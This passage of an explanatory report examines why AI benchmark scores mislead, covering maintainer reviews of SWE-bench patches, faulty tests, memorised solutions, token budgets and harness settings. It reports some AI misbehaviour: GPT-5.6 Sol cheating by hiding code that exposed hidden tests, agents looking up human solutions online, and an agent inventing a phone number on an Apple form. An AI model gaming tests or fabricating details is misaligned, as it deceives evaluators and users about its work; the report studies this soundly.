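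The projects also have hundreds of contributors, so they need stricter rules on documentation and formatting than many companies' internal code does. The reviewers were METR's own staff, who may not judge code as the maintainers would.

In March 2026, METR published a larger study in which actual maintainers judged AI-written patches. Two of the four maintainers were from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one was from Sphinx (a documentation tool) and one was from pytest (a testing tool). These are three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified, and the study covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

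The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the projects had merged. METR told them that some patches came from people, but not which ones. Maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated the patch's progress towards being mergeable. The AI patches came from test runs by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The main analysis used maintainers' reviews only for patches that had passed the automatic grader, and counted every other patch as rejected.

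The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though the projects had merged all of them in the past. They rated the average human patch as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many rejections probably turned on small matters about which maintainers differ. A model shouldn't lose points for this strictness, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accept patches for 34% of a model's issues, the adjusted score is

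34 / 68 = 50%

which means half the human rate. The automatic grader needed no such adjustment because all the human patches passed it.

After adjusting for noise in maintainers' decisions, their acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automatic grader's score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that the tests passed about 58% of attempts on average, while maintainers would have merged about 23%, or about 33% after the adjustment. METR says maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after the adjustment.

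The adjustment is sensible but rough. Dividing by 68% assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. If they also accept some bad patches, the adjusted scores are too high. And with only 47 human patches, the 68% has a standard error of about 7 points, which the published margins don't include. The true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would adjust the 34% in the example to anywhere from 62% down to 42%. But the main result holds even with a baseline of 55%, since the average gap would still be about 16 points.

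The gap also remained when METR recounted the results, passing any patch that a maintainer considered more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met that standard, but the models' scores were still only about half what the automatic grader gave them. The gap appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Since one person did all the pytest reviews, some of that difference may come from the reviewer.

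### Why maintainers said no

Some of the rejected patches worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project or didn't properly fix the issue. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* emphasises that many rejections were for these functional errors, not for style. A patch that doesn't fix the bug is a false pass by any standard, but only someone who has to maintain the code would say the same of a clumsy patch that works.

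The mix of faults differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches had faults in their core function. With Claude 4 Opus, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now failed only on code quality, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5 wrote substantially worse code by the maintainers' standards than the Anthropic models.

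Scores from the automatic grader rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than acceptance by maintainers. This is weak evidence that models are learning to pass tests without learning to write better software. The standard error is 5.5 points, so the difference isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance by maintainers rose faster than grader scores.

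Even a real difference in points would be hard to interpret. Suppose maintainers always accept half of the patches that pass the tests. If a new model raises the test score from 40% to 80%, the acceptance rate rises from 20% to 40%. The acceptance rate gains half as many points as the test score, even though a passing patch is as likely to be accepted as before.

METR also converted the results into time horizons. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's was about 50 minutes when the automatic grader judged its work and about 8 minutes when the maintainers did, which METR describes as roughly a sevenfold overstatement. The exact values are uncertain because SWE-bench Verified contains a narrow range of task lengths, and METR trusts only the conclusion that the automatic grader gives a much longer horizon. If the factor of seven applied to METR's main series, where the horizon doubles every 207 days, models would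 reach a given horizon about 19 months later by the maintainers' standard than on the published curve. That assumes the gap stays constant, which nobody has shown.

The models had one attempt each and couldn't revise their patches after feedback, as human contributors usually can. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of satisfying the maintainers, and it expects that better prompts would fix many of the problems with quality and conventions. But the models benefited from the maintainers ignoring missing tests at METR's request. Missing tests alone would have been enough to reject all four passing attempts in the August study.

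The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so it would be wrong to subtract 24 points from a score published in late 2026. But the study does show that a substantial gap existed for several models in a row on the most widely quoted coding benchmark of the time. In a separate trial, covered in a later section, METR found that experienced developers worked more slowly with AI, and the gap makes that result a little less surprising.

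### Tests that reject correct work

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified because many tests in the original SWE-bench could reject a correct fix. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original problems, three engineers to each, and OpenAI kept 500. The company later rechecked 138 of those that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers examining each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of these 138 problems had serious flaws in their tests or description.

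More than a third of the audited problems had tests that required one particular way of writing the solution. In a problem from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentions. A model can fix the bug correctly and still fail because it gave its function a different name.

In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the problem description hadn't asked for. For example, a problem from sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics, describes one fault in a function that computes roots. The human developer had fixed three faults in one pull request, and the benchmark uses the tests for all three. Models often fixed the described fault but failed the tests for the other two.

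Flaws of this kind affect 82 problems (59.4% of 138), or about 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved every sound problem and none of these would score about 84%. The best published scores rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, so the leading models were already close to that score. Slow progress at that level could easily be due to the flawed problems rather than the models' ability.

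This seems to contradict the March study, in which METR assumed that maintainers would also reject any patch that failed the tests. METR checked this assumption on 31 failed patches covering 27 issues and found only one issue (3.7%) where maintainers would have accepted a patch the tests had rejected.

Most of the difference comes from how the two organisations chose their problems. OpenAI looked at problems that a strong model kept failing, which is where faulty tests accumulate, while METR did not restrict its check to such problems. Faulty tests could account for at most 82 of a model's failures, which is 27% of the total if it fails 300 of the 500 problems and 82% if it fails only 100.

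The two organisations also counted different things. OpenAI counted problems whose tests or descriptions could make a correct solution fail, while METR counted patches that maintainers would have merged. A patch that fails an unfair test may still be bad. Even if it works correctly, it may be too untidy to merge, in which case the failure is false by OpenAI's standard but not by METR's. Finally, 27 issues is a small sample, and even if METR had drawn it at random, the true figure could be as high as 19%.

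Each organisation searched mainly for one kind of mistake. METR's maintainers read mostly patches that had passed, so they found false passes. OpenAI's engineers looked only at problems that its model often failed, and didn't check the other 362 for tests that were too lax. By a maintainer's standard, false passes clearly outweighed false failures for the models METR studied. The balance could well be different for a model that scores above 80%, and for a reader who cares only whether the code works.

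### Two more benchmarks with the same problem

After the February audit, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. In July 2026 it withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken.

An automatic filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated these by running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision on each. The researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and they judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. Neither review covered the tasks the filter hadn't flagged, so the true number could be higher.

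Many of the flaws lower scores by causing false failures, as in the older benchmark. Some tests insist on unstated details, and some prompts leave out requirements or point the model in the wrong direction. But OpenAI also found tests that checked too little of the requested feature, which raises scores by letting incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose these weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks.

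The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that fails fewer than 20% of all tasks must have passed some broken ones, amounting to at least 10% of the benchmark. Some of those passes may be legitimate, because a model can guess an unstated requirement or write a complete solution to a task with weak tests. Others may come from incomplete or memorized solutions, and the pass rate alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

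These problems come partly from reusing tests that developers wrote to check their own changes, not to judge every possible solution to an issue. Developers often write these tests after a long discussion with other contributors. A benchmark that experts write from scratch might have fewer errors.

FrontierMath is such a benchmark, with hundreds of original problems in advanced mathematics that can take a specialist hours or days. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number, and gets a point only if the answer is correct. On June 12, 2026, Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026). It corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338.

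Errors in unit tests can cause either false passes or false failures. In FrontierMath, a wrong answer in the key almost always causes a false failure, because a false pass would require the model to make the same mistake as the author. Consistent with this, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board in the new version, while the ranking of the models stayed similar. The old version was therefore reasonably good for comparing models' mathematical ability but poor for measuring how much mathematics any of them could do.

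The rise may have been very large for some models. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post that relies on secondary leaderboards, gives GPT-5.5 about 35% on the hardest tier before the correction and 72.5% after it. The original tier had 50 problems, so 35% is about 18 solved. The new version has 43 problems, 12 of them corrected. Even if GPT-5.5 solved all 12 in addition to the original 18, it would reach only 30 of 43, or 70%. The corrections could explain nearly all of the jump, but only if the model solved almost every corrected problem, so different settings or ordinary variation between attempts probably contributed.

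Experts had badly underestimated the number of errors. Second reviewers checked a random sample of problems for Epoch AI and found errors in about 1 in 20. In a later analysis, Epoch AI allowed for errors in 10% of problems, which it considered conservative, and concluded that another 20% were probably too hard for the models of the time. But 42% of problems had errors, so faulty problems could account for everything the models had failed to solve, and Epoch AI's conclusion no longer follows.

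### Answers the model has already seen

A correct result can also overstate a model's ability if the model already knew the answer. The risk is especially high for SWE-bench Verified because its problems and solutions are public, and developers train models on public code. Kapoor and colleagues point out that training data can also contain close paraphrases of test problems, which a search for exact copies would miss.

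OpenAI looked for leaks by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark for up to 15 turns per problem. Each of the three could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some problems. Gemini 3 Flash produced the description and the fix for one Django problem, including the line numbers, when given only the problem's ID.

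GPT-5 had access to the correct solutions during this exercise, so it could have given hints by accident. OpenAI used another model to check the clearest cases for such hints. A more serious limitation is that a model may recall a fix after 15 turns of prompting but not use it in a normal attempt.

But OpenAI also gives an example from a normal attempt at another Django problem, where the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that isn't in the problem description. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1, and suggested that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. If leaked knowledge explains all 31, it added 6.2 percentage points to the model's score.

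Those 31 patches may be good code, so the grader wasn't necessarily wrong about them. But they don't show that the model could do equally well on a problem whose solution it hadn't seen. Leaked solutions also help models pass faulty tests, because remembering the original solution is one of the few ways to satisfy a test that rejects other correct solutions. As models near the top of a benchmark with both problems, further gains depend more and more on memory.

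Writing new problems and keeping them private reduces the risk that a model has memorised the answers, but doesn't remove every doubt about its score. Epoch AI has published only 12 FrontierMath problems, but OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. A model with internet access can also look up answers. METR excluded several attempts from its August 2025 study because the agent had looked up the human solution on GitHub.

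### Cheating and the three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Looking up a solution is a mild case of what testers call cheating. METR (2026) defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. For example, in its intermediate submissions, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes hid code that revealed the hidden tests.

Whoever calculates the score then has to decide what to do with the attempts that involved cheating. METR tried all three options:

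| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although the model and its attempts are the same. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

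Counting a cheating attempt as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting it as a failure makes sense for a customer, who gets nothing useful from a program that only fools a test, but it may understate what the model can do, since the model might have been able to solve the task without cheating. Leaving such attempts out left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the confidence interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

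METR had no usable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared. From these, it judged that the model was probably not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before publication. METR says that their review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

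METR believes that the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of a task can also affect how often a model cheats. So a time horizon that counts cheating as failure partly measures how well the testers' instructions discouraged shortcuts and how well the testers detected them, since undetected cheating wrongly counts as a pass.

### When another model does the grading

Unit tests can't check whether documentation is clear or whether a report answers the client's question. Another AI model can try to judge such things, and it costs far less than a human expert. An AI judge could check for most of the faults METR's staff found in August 2025, though METR left open at the time how well such judges would work.

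In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, agents and engineers examined the same tasks, so their judgments can be roughly compared. For tasks the agent process flagged, the engineers' judgments about the type of problem overlapped with those of the agent process in 74% of cases. They disagreed most about tests that check too little, which the engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. The agents seem to have found it harder to notice what was missing than what was wrong. If the same is true when models grade work, they will tend to pass incomplete results. This evidence is indirect, since the agents were auditing tests rather than marking answers, and a researcher had the final say.

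An AI-assisted review of the FrontierMath benchmark evidently caught many mistakes that expert mathematicians had missed. Human second reviewers had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that the AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and a thorough human review then brought the total to 42%. But people checked the AI-assisted review's findings before Epoch corrected the benchmark, whereas usually nobody checks each decision when a model grades thousands of answers.

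Benchmark builders often report only how frequently a model grader agrees with human experts, as with Google DeepMind's MKA. Separate rates for false passes and false failures would be much more useful, because the agreement rate alone doesn't show whether the grader's mistakes raise or lower the score. It would also help to know whether the grader makes more mistakes on some models than on others, since a grader trained on similar data to the model it marks may have learned the same errors and accept its wrong answers.

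Using a model as the grader also creates a new way to cheat. A confident summary at the top of a report has no effect on a unit test, but it might lead a model grader to rate the analysis below it as sound. METR warned that improving models against an incomplete automatic score could encourage them to exploit its gaps. Training against a model grader carries a similar risk, because the model being trained is also rewarded for work that the grader wrongly accepts.

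Human experts can be fooled too, and their time is scarce. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes a test of AI-written mathematical proofs for which paid experts met at Harvard for two days of intensive review. Reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more. The experts accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and easy to repair, which is roughly a journal's standard for "accept with minor revisions". Some proofs were borderline, so the final scores depended partly on how much repair the experts counted as minor.

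## How much more can a model do with a bigger budget, better tools and repeated attempts?

If a test stops a model early or withholds a tool it would normally have, the model may fail a task it could otherwise have finished, even if the grading is perfect. Elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance, consists largely of removing such limits, but most benchmarks leave them in place.

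Cost is the main reason benchmarks don't give models more generous conditions. According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, many programming benchmarks spend only about $1 to $10 on each task, even when the work would take a person weeks. Benchmark designers also want equal conditions, and a harness tuned to one model puts the others at a disadvantage. And with hundreds of tasks, nobody can watch every attempt and restart tools that crash.

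Some tests only work with a tight limit. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, normally caps its shorter cybersecurity tasks at 2.5 million tokens, counting everything the model reads and writes. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. AISI says that without the cap, models would succeed too often for it to calculate their time horizons. It accepts that the cap makes models look weaker than they are.

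### What more tokens buy

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI (2026) measured how much such caps matter. They gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks, with budgets 10 to 1,000 times the usual size. When a transcript grew too long for the model, the harness replaced the older part with a summary, a process called compaction. Models could submit up to 999 answers per task.

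AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on two software benchmarks. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running its code.

The effect was much larger on AISI's cybersecurity tasks. For the best recent models, the 80% time horizon (the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time) rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. A fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first, so the measured time horizon depends partly on the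 cap.

One of AISI's tests simulates an attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A cap of 2.5 million would have hidden the difference between models that could finish the attack with a larger budget and models that couldn't.

The token cap also affects how fast progress appears to be. For models released over the past year, the trend in AISI's time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, because newer models, on average, made better use of the extra budget. But on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test, they did worse than their predecessors.

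Extra tokens bring smaller and smaller returns. In its cybersecurity tests, AISI found that every doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. With a budget of B tokens,

score ≈ a + b log₂ B

where b is the gain from each doubling. If b is 4 points, raising a score from 40% to 60% takes five doublings, or 32 times as many tokens. A criminal group with one valuable target might happily pay that. A company that wants to process 10,000 invoices probably wouldn't. The line also can't continue forever, since no score exceeds 100%, but AISI saw no levelling off between 10 million and 100 million tokens in its simulated attacks.

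Some of these gains depended on feedback that an ordinary user may not be able to give. McFadyen and colleagues ran their experiment both with and without telling the model whether each submitted answer was correct. They ran the cybersecurity tests only with this feedback, which is fairly realistic because a hacker usually knows when a break-in has worked. But someone who asks a model a hard chemistry question can't tell it whether each answer is right. Feedback mattered most on SWE-bench Pro and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, so the best results on those two benchmarks are a poor guide to what a user gets without an answer key.

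### Five attempts at the same task

Repeated attempts also need someone or something that can recognise a correct answer. Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, known as pass@k, is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and the chance that all of them succeed, known as pass^k, is

pᵏ

If a model has a 60% chance of solving a task on each of five independent attempts, it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once and an 8% chance of succeeding every time. A mathematician who can verify a proof by computer will care about the 99%, while an airline that lets the model issue refunds will care much more about the 8%.

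The 99% isn't worth much to someone who has to read five legal memos to find the good one. An automatic grader can do the reading, but the false passes from the previous section then become a serious problem. Suppose the grader accepts all good work and a share e of bad work, and the model keeps trying until the grader accepts something. The chance that the accepted result is good is

p / (p + (1 − p)e)

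If a checker accepts every good result and 5% of bad ones, and the model succeeds 60% of the time, 97% of the accepted results are good. If the model succeeds only 1% of the time, just 17% are good. More attempts don't improve that percentage, because each one is another chance for bad work to get through. Repeated attempts are therefore least reliable on very hard tasks, where people are most tempted to use them.

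Real attempts also aren't independent. A model that misinterprets a task on one attempt will often do so again. As described earlier, GPT-5 always solved about a third of METR's roughly two-hour tasks and never solved another third, which fits this pattern. If its success rate on each of the remaining tasks were 50%, it would solve about 66% of all the tasks at least once in five attempts and 34% on all five. A model with a 50% chance on every task would have the same average score, but it would solve about 97% at least once and 3% on all five. The average score alone therefore can't show how much a model would gain from more attempts.

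A user with a fixed budget must also choose between one long attempt and several short ones. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares the two for four agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It uses the Elo scale, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 of winning. Making ten times as many independent attempts gains exactly 400 points, because the best of 11 equally promising attempts is ten times as likely to be in a group of ten as to be the one left over. At first, continuing a single session often gained more than this. Later it gained less, and starting afresh became the better use of tokens.

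The turning point varied between systems and tasks. McFadyen and colleagues found that separate attempts helped most on plain questions and least on tasks where the model works in an environment that keeps its changes, such as a folder of code. That makes sense, because an agent that starts over on a large program loses its earlier work.

### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

A different harness can change a score more than a larger budget does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and goals. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in its first results.

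In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI looked for the cause. After each move, the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning, the text it writes for itself before acting. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion of old moves with compaction. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but it uses the same settings in its own products, and neither gives the model any information about the games.

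In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. Its Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness preserves the private reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and the cost of each test at six levels of reasoning effort, including these three:

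| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

With the better harness and no extra reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher than it did with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. The higher-scoring runs also cost less, so a larger budget can't explain the difference.

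ARC Prize treats the two scores as measuring different things. The Standard harness compares models under identical conditions, and ARC Prize believes that a future model with general human-level ability should be able to solve the games under them. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model performs with the memory features its developer built for it. That score is probably more useful to someone deciding whether to use Astra, because few customers would delete the model's reasoning after every step. The Standard score is better for ranking models from different companies, although using the same harness for every model can still hurt some more than others.

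Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. On the Standard harness, scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, so even a score of 99.9% is little evidence of how the model would handle the messy office work discussed earlier.

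### An app, a compiler and a 19-day programming job

Deleted reasoning is an incidental obstacle, like the CAPTCHAs described earlier. Others include a blocked login, a safety filter that refuses a harmless request, and a tool that crashes. Kapoor and colleagues let people fix such problems in their open-world evaluations, provided they record every intervention.

Their first evaluation, CRUX #1, was the $1,000 experiment with an iPhone app. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a virtual Mac, an email account and an Apple developer account, and ran it in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness that can control a browser. In about 45 minutes, the agent built a simple breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app for review. Apple made its decision ten days later, and the app is now in the App Store.

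People intervened five times. Four interventions had causes outside the agent: Apple blocks simulated clicks in some security dialogs, a person had to approve the release, and the harness crashed once. The fifth was avoidable, because the agent had forgotten where to find login details it had already received. After a team member told it to reuse them, it found a stored key that let it continue without logging in.

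Development and submission cost $25 of the $1,000. Nearly all the rest paid for checking whether Apple had replied. The researchers had set the harness to check every five minutes instead of every half hour, which made this much more expensive. Partway through, without being asked, the agent passed the job to helper agents and shortened its memory files, and the cost fell from $35 to $3 an hour.

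Apple approved the app for publication despite some poor work. The sound switch did nothing, the store screenshot had obvious formatting errors, and the agent invented a phone number when Apple's form asked for one. Publication was therefore a fairly lenient test of quality. The experiment does show that an agent can get through most of a bureaucratic process, which few coding benchmarks test.

Building a C compiler was a much larger programming task. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had a team of Claude agents work on one for two weeks, at a cost of $20,000. The compiler passed 99% of a demanding set of standard tests and could compile the Linux kernel and the game Doom. But the programs it produced ran less efficiently than those from GCC, a widely used compiler, even with GCC's optimisations turned off. At around 100,000 lines of code, the agents' bug fixes began to break features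 that already worked. The first complaint on the project's public list of problems is titled "Hello world does not compile", referring to the first program most beginners write.

Enthusiasts compared the compiler with earlier agents' work, while critics compared it with what a good compiler engineer would produce. Kapoor and colleagues consider the compiler strong evidence that agents can work productively for a long time on a well-specified task, but weaker evidence that the result is fit for use. That seems right, and METR similarly found that code can pass its tests and still be unfit to merge.

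MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, turns this kind of project into a benchmark. An agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It can run the original, read the documentation and see some of the tests, but it has no internet access. Epoch AI counts a task as solved only if the new program's output matches the original's on every test, including the roughly one-third that are hidden.

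One target is gotree, a bioinformatics program with about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it without AI. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and spent $251. Its best versions failed one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI calls them near-perfect, but they don't count as solutions under the strict rule. A $10 limit would have stopped the agent at 4% of that spending.

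Another run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. The public ranking now allows seven days and 10 billion tokens per attempt, with three attempts at each of 30 tasks. If each of those 90 attempts cost as much as the gotree run, testing one model would cost about $22,600. In June 2026, Epoch AI reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate, at 56%.

These results probably carry over to other programming jobs with an equally precise specification, but such jobs are rare. Running the original program settles any question about how the new one should behave, and no client could answer every such question. The models have probably also seen the original code in training. Epoch AI found that they rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on others they had partly memorised. Memorisation may have helped, but it can't explain all the successes.

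### How often does it work?

After a single success, like the one with the iPhone app, a model's success rate could still be almost anything. If 20 teams each made one attempt with a model that succeeds 5% of the time, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of them had a success to publish. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend reporting success rates over many attempts, or per dollar, wherever a team can afford to.

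In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured how reliably AI agents perform. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the researchers used 26 of its tasks after excluding 24 that contained errors. Each model attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also rephrased the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random.

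Over those two years, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Models often failed tasks they had solved in another attempt. Most coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when the same request was worded differently. Recent models estimated their overall success rate better, but on GAIA they did not get better at identifying which of their own answers were wrong, so a user can't rely on checking only the answers to which the model assigns low confidence.

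Part of this slow progress comes from how Rabanser and colleagues define consistency. If a model solves a task in a share p of its attempts, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

A model that always fails gets a consistency score of 1, the same as a model that always succeeds. If it improves to solving the task three times out of five, its consistency drops to 0.04, although most users would prefer the improved model. The researchers wanted a measure separate from accuracy, and such a measure is useful for diagnosis. But pass^k is more relevant for the airline with the refunds, and it can rise while consistency falls. Two benchmarks with one harness each are also a narrow basis for conclusions about agents in general.

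Time horizons also depend heavily on how much reliability a user needs. In the earlier example, a model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 1 has an 80% horizon of about 23 minutes. With a flatter curve, where β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is 12 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found roughly that ratio in their 2025 data. If it also held for Claude Opus 4.6, which has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the model's 80% horizon would be about two and a half hours.

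For 99% reliability, one of the same two curves gives a horizon of about two and a half minutes and the other gives about 18 seconds. Toby Ord's half-life model, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, gives 52 seconds. These figures are too uncertain to use for planning, and benchmarks can't measure 99% reliability well because faulty tests alone can cause a failure rate above 1%. But the figures help explain how a model can complete a day's work in a demonstration and still be a poor choice for a five-minute job that must never go wrong.

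### When a bigger budget doesn't help

Most of the successes above came on tasks where the agent could check its progress. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) describes agents that train other models. On an easy target, school mathematics, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the last 11 million tokens added only 2.1 points. On harder targets, agents that started with the wrong strategy used the extra tokens to refine it.

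A later CRUX study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), tested this on open-ended research. It gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about controlling the personalities of language models, and the other was about detecting when data have changed too much for a model to handle. The papers weren't public, so the agent couldn't look up their findings. It had six days, $3,000 for its own tokens and separate credits for running experiments. One of each paper's authors then reviewed the agent's version.

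Both reviewers rejected the agents' work, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with almost no help. Before the study, 9 of 11 colleagues had wrongly predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first ideas resembled the original authors' ideas, but the agents dropped them after small, weak experiments and never made a fresh start.

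Both agents spent less than half of their $3,000 budgets. Both had AI reviewers, and the agents' own reviewer did not recommend acceptance in any round of revision. It raised many of the faults the human experts later found, such as hand-picked data. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims.

To check whether the harness had caused the failures, the researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This agent failed in similar ways but had the opposite problem with money. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly. A larger budget might have helped there. Kirgis and colleagues think more time or money wouldn't have changed the main result, but they didn't test this. More reasoning did help, since earlier trial runs without the extra reasoning had produced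 much worse papers.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and they disclose this. Even so, the scores were low enough that a somewhat kinder reviewer would probably have rejected both papers too. The same group had also seen a weaker model use a similar harness to publish an iPhone app, so its methods don't make every agent fail.

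In principle, someone could run 50 such agents and keep the best paper. That would require a reviewer that can recognise good research. The AI reviewers in this study saw only bad papers, so it can't show whether they could do this. The original authors might well have spotted the dead ends on the first day, but the experiment did not allow them to give the agents hints about direction.

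## What can a person and a model achieve together over a long session?

People who spend an afternoon working with a model routinely read its drafts, notice when it has misunderstood, and tell it to try something else. Scores from tests that a model takes alone leave out this help, which is the main reason to think that benchmarks understate what people can get done with AI. How much they understate it depends on what the person does.

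### What the person adds

A person can choose suitable tasks, split them into parts, supply context, catch errors and finish the last part of the work.

The user's choice of tasks matters because a model can be reliable on some tasks and hopeless on others of the same length, as GPT-5's results on METR's two-hour tasks showed. A user who can tell these apart will give the model the tasks it always solves and do the hopeless ones herself. The model's success rate on the work she gives it then rises well above its benchmark average, although the model hasn't improved.

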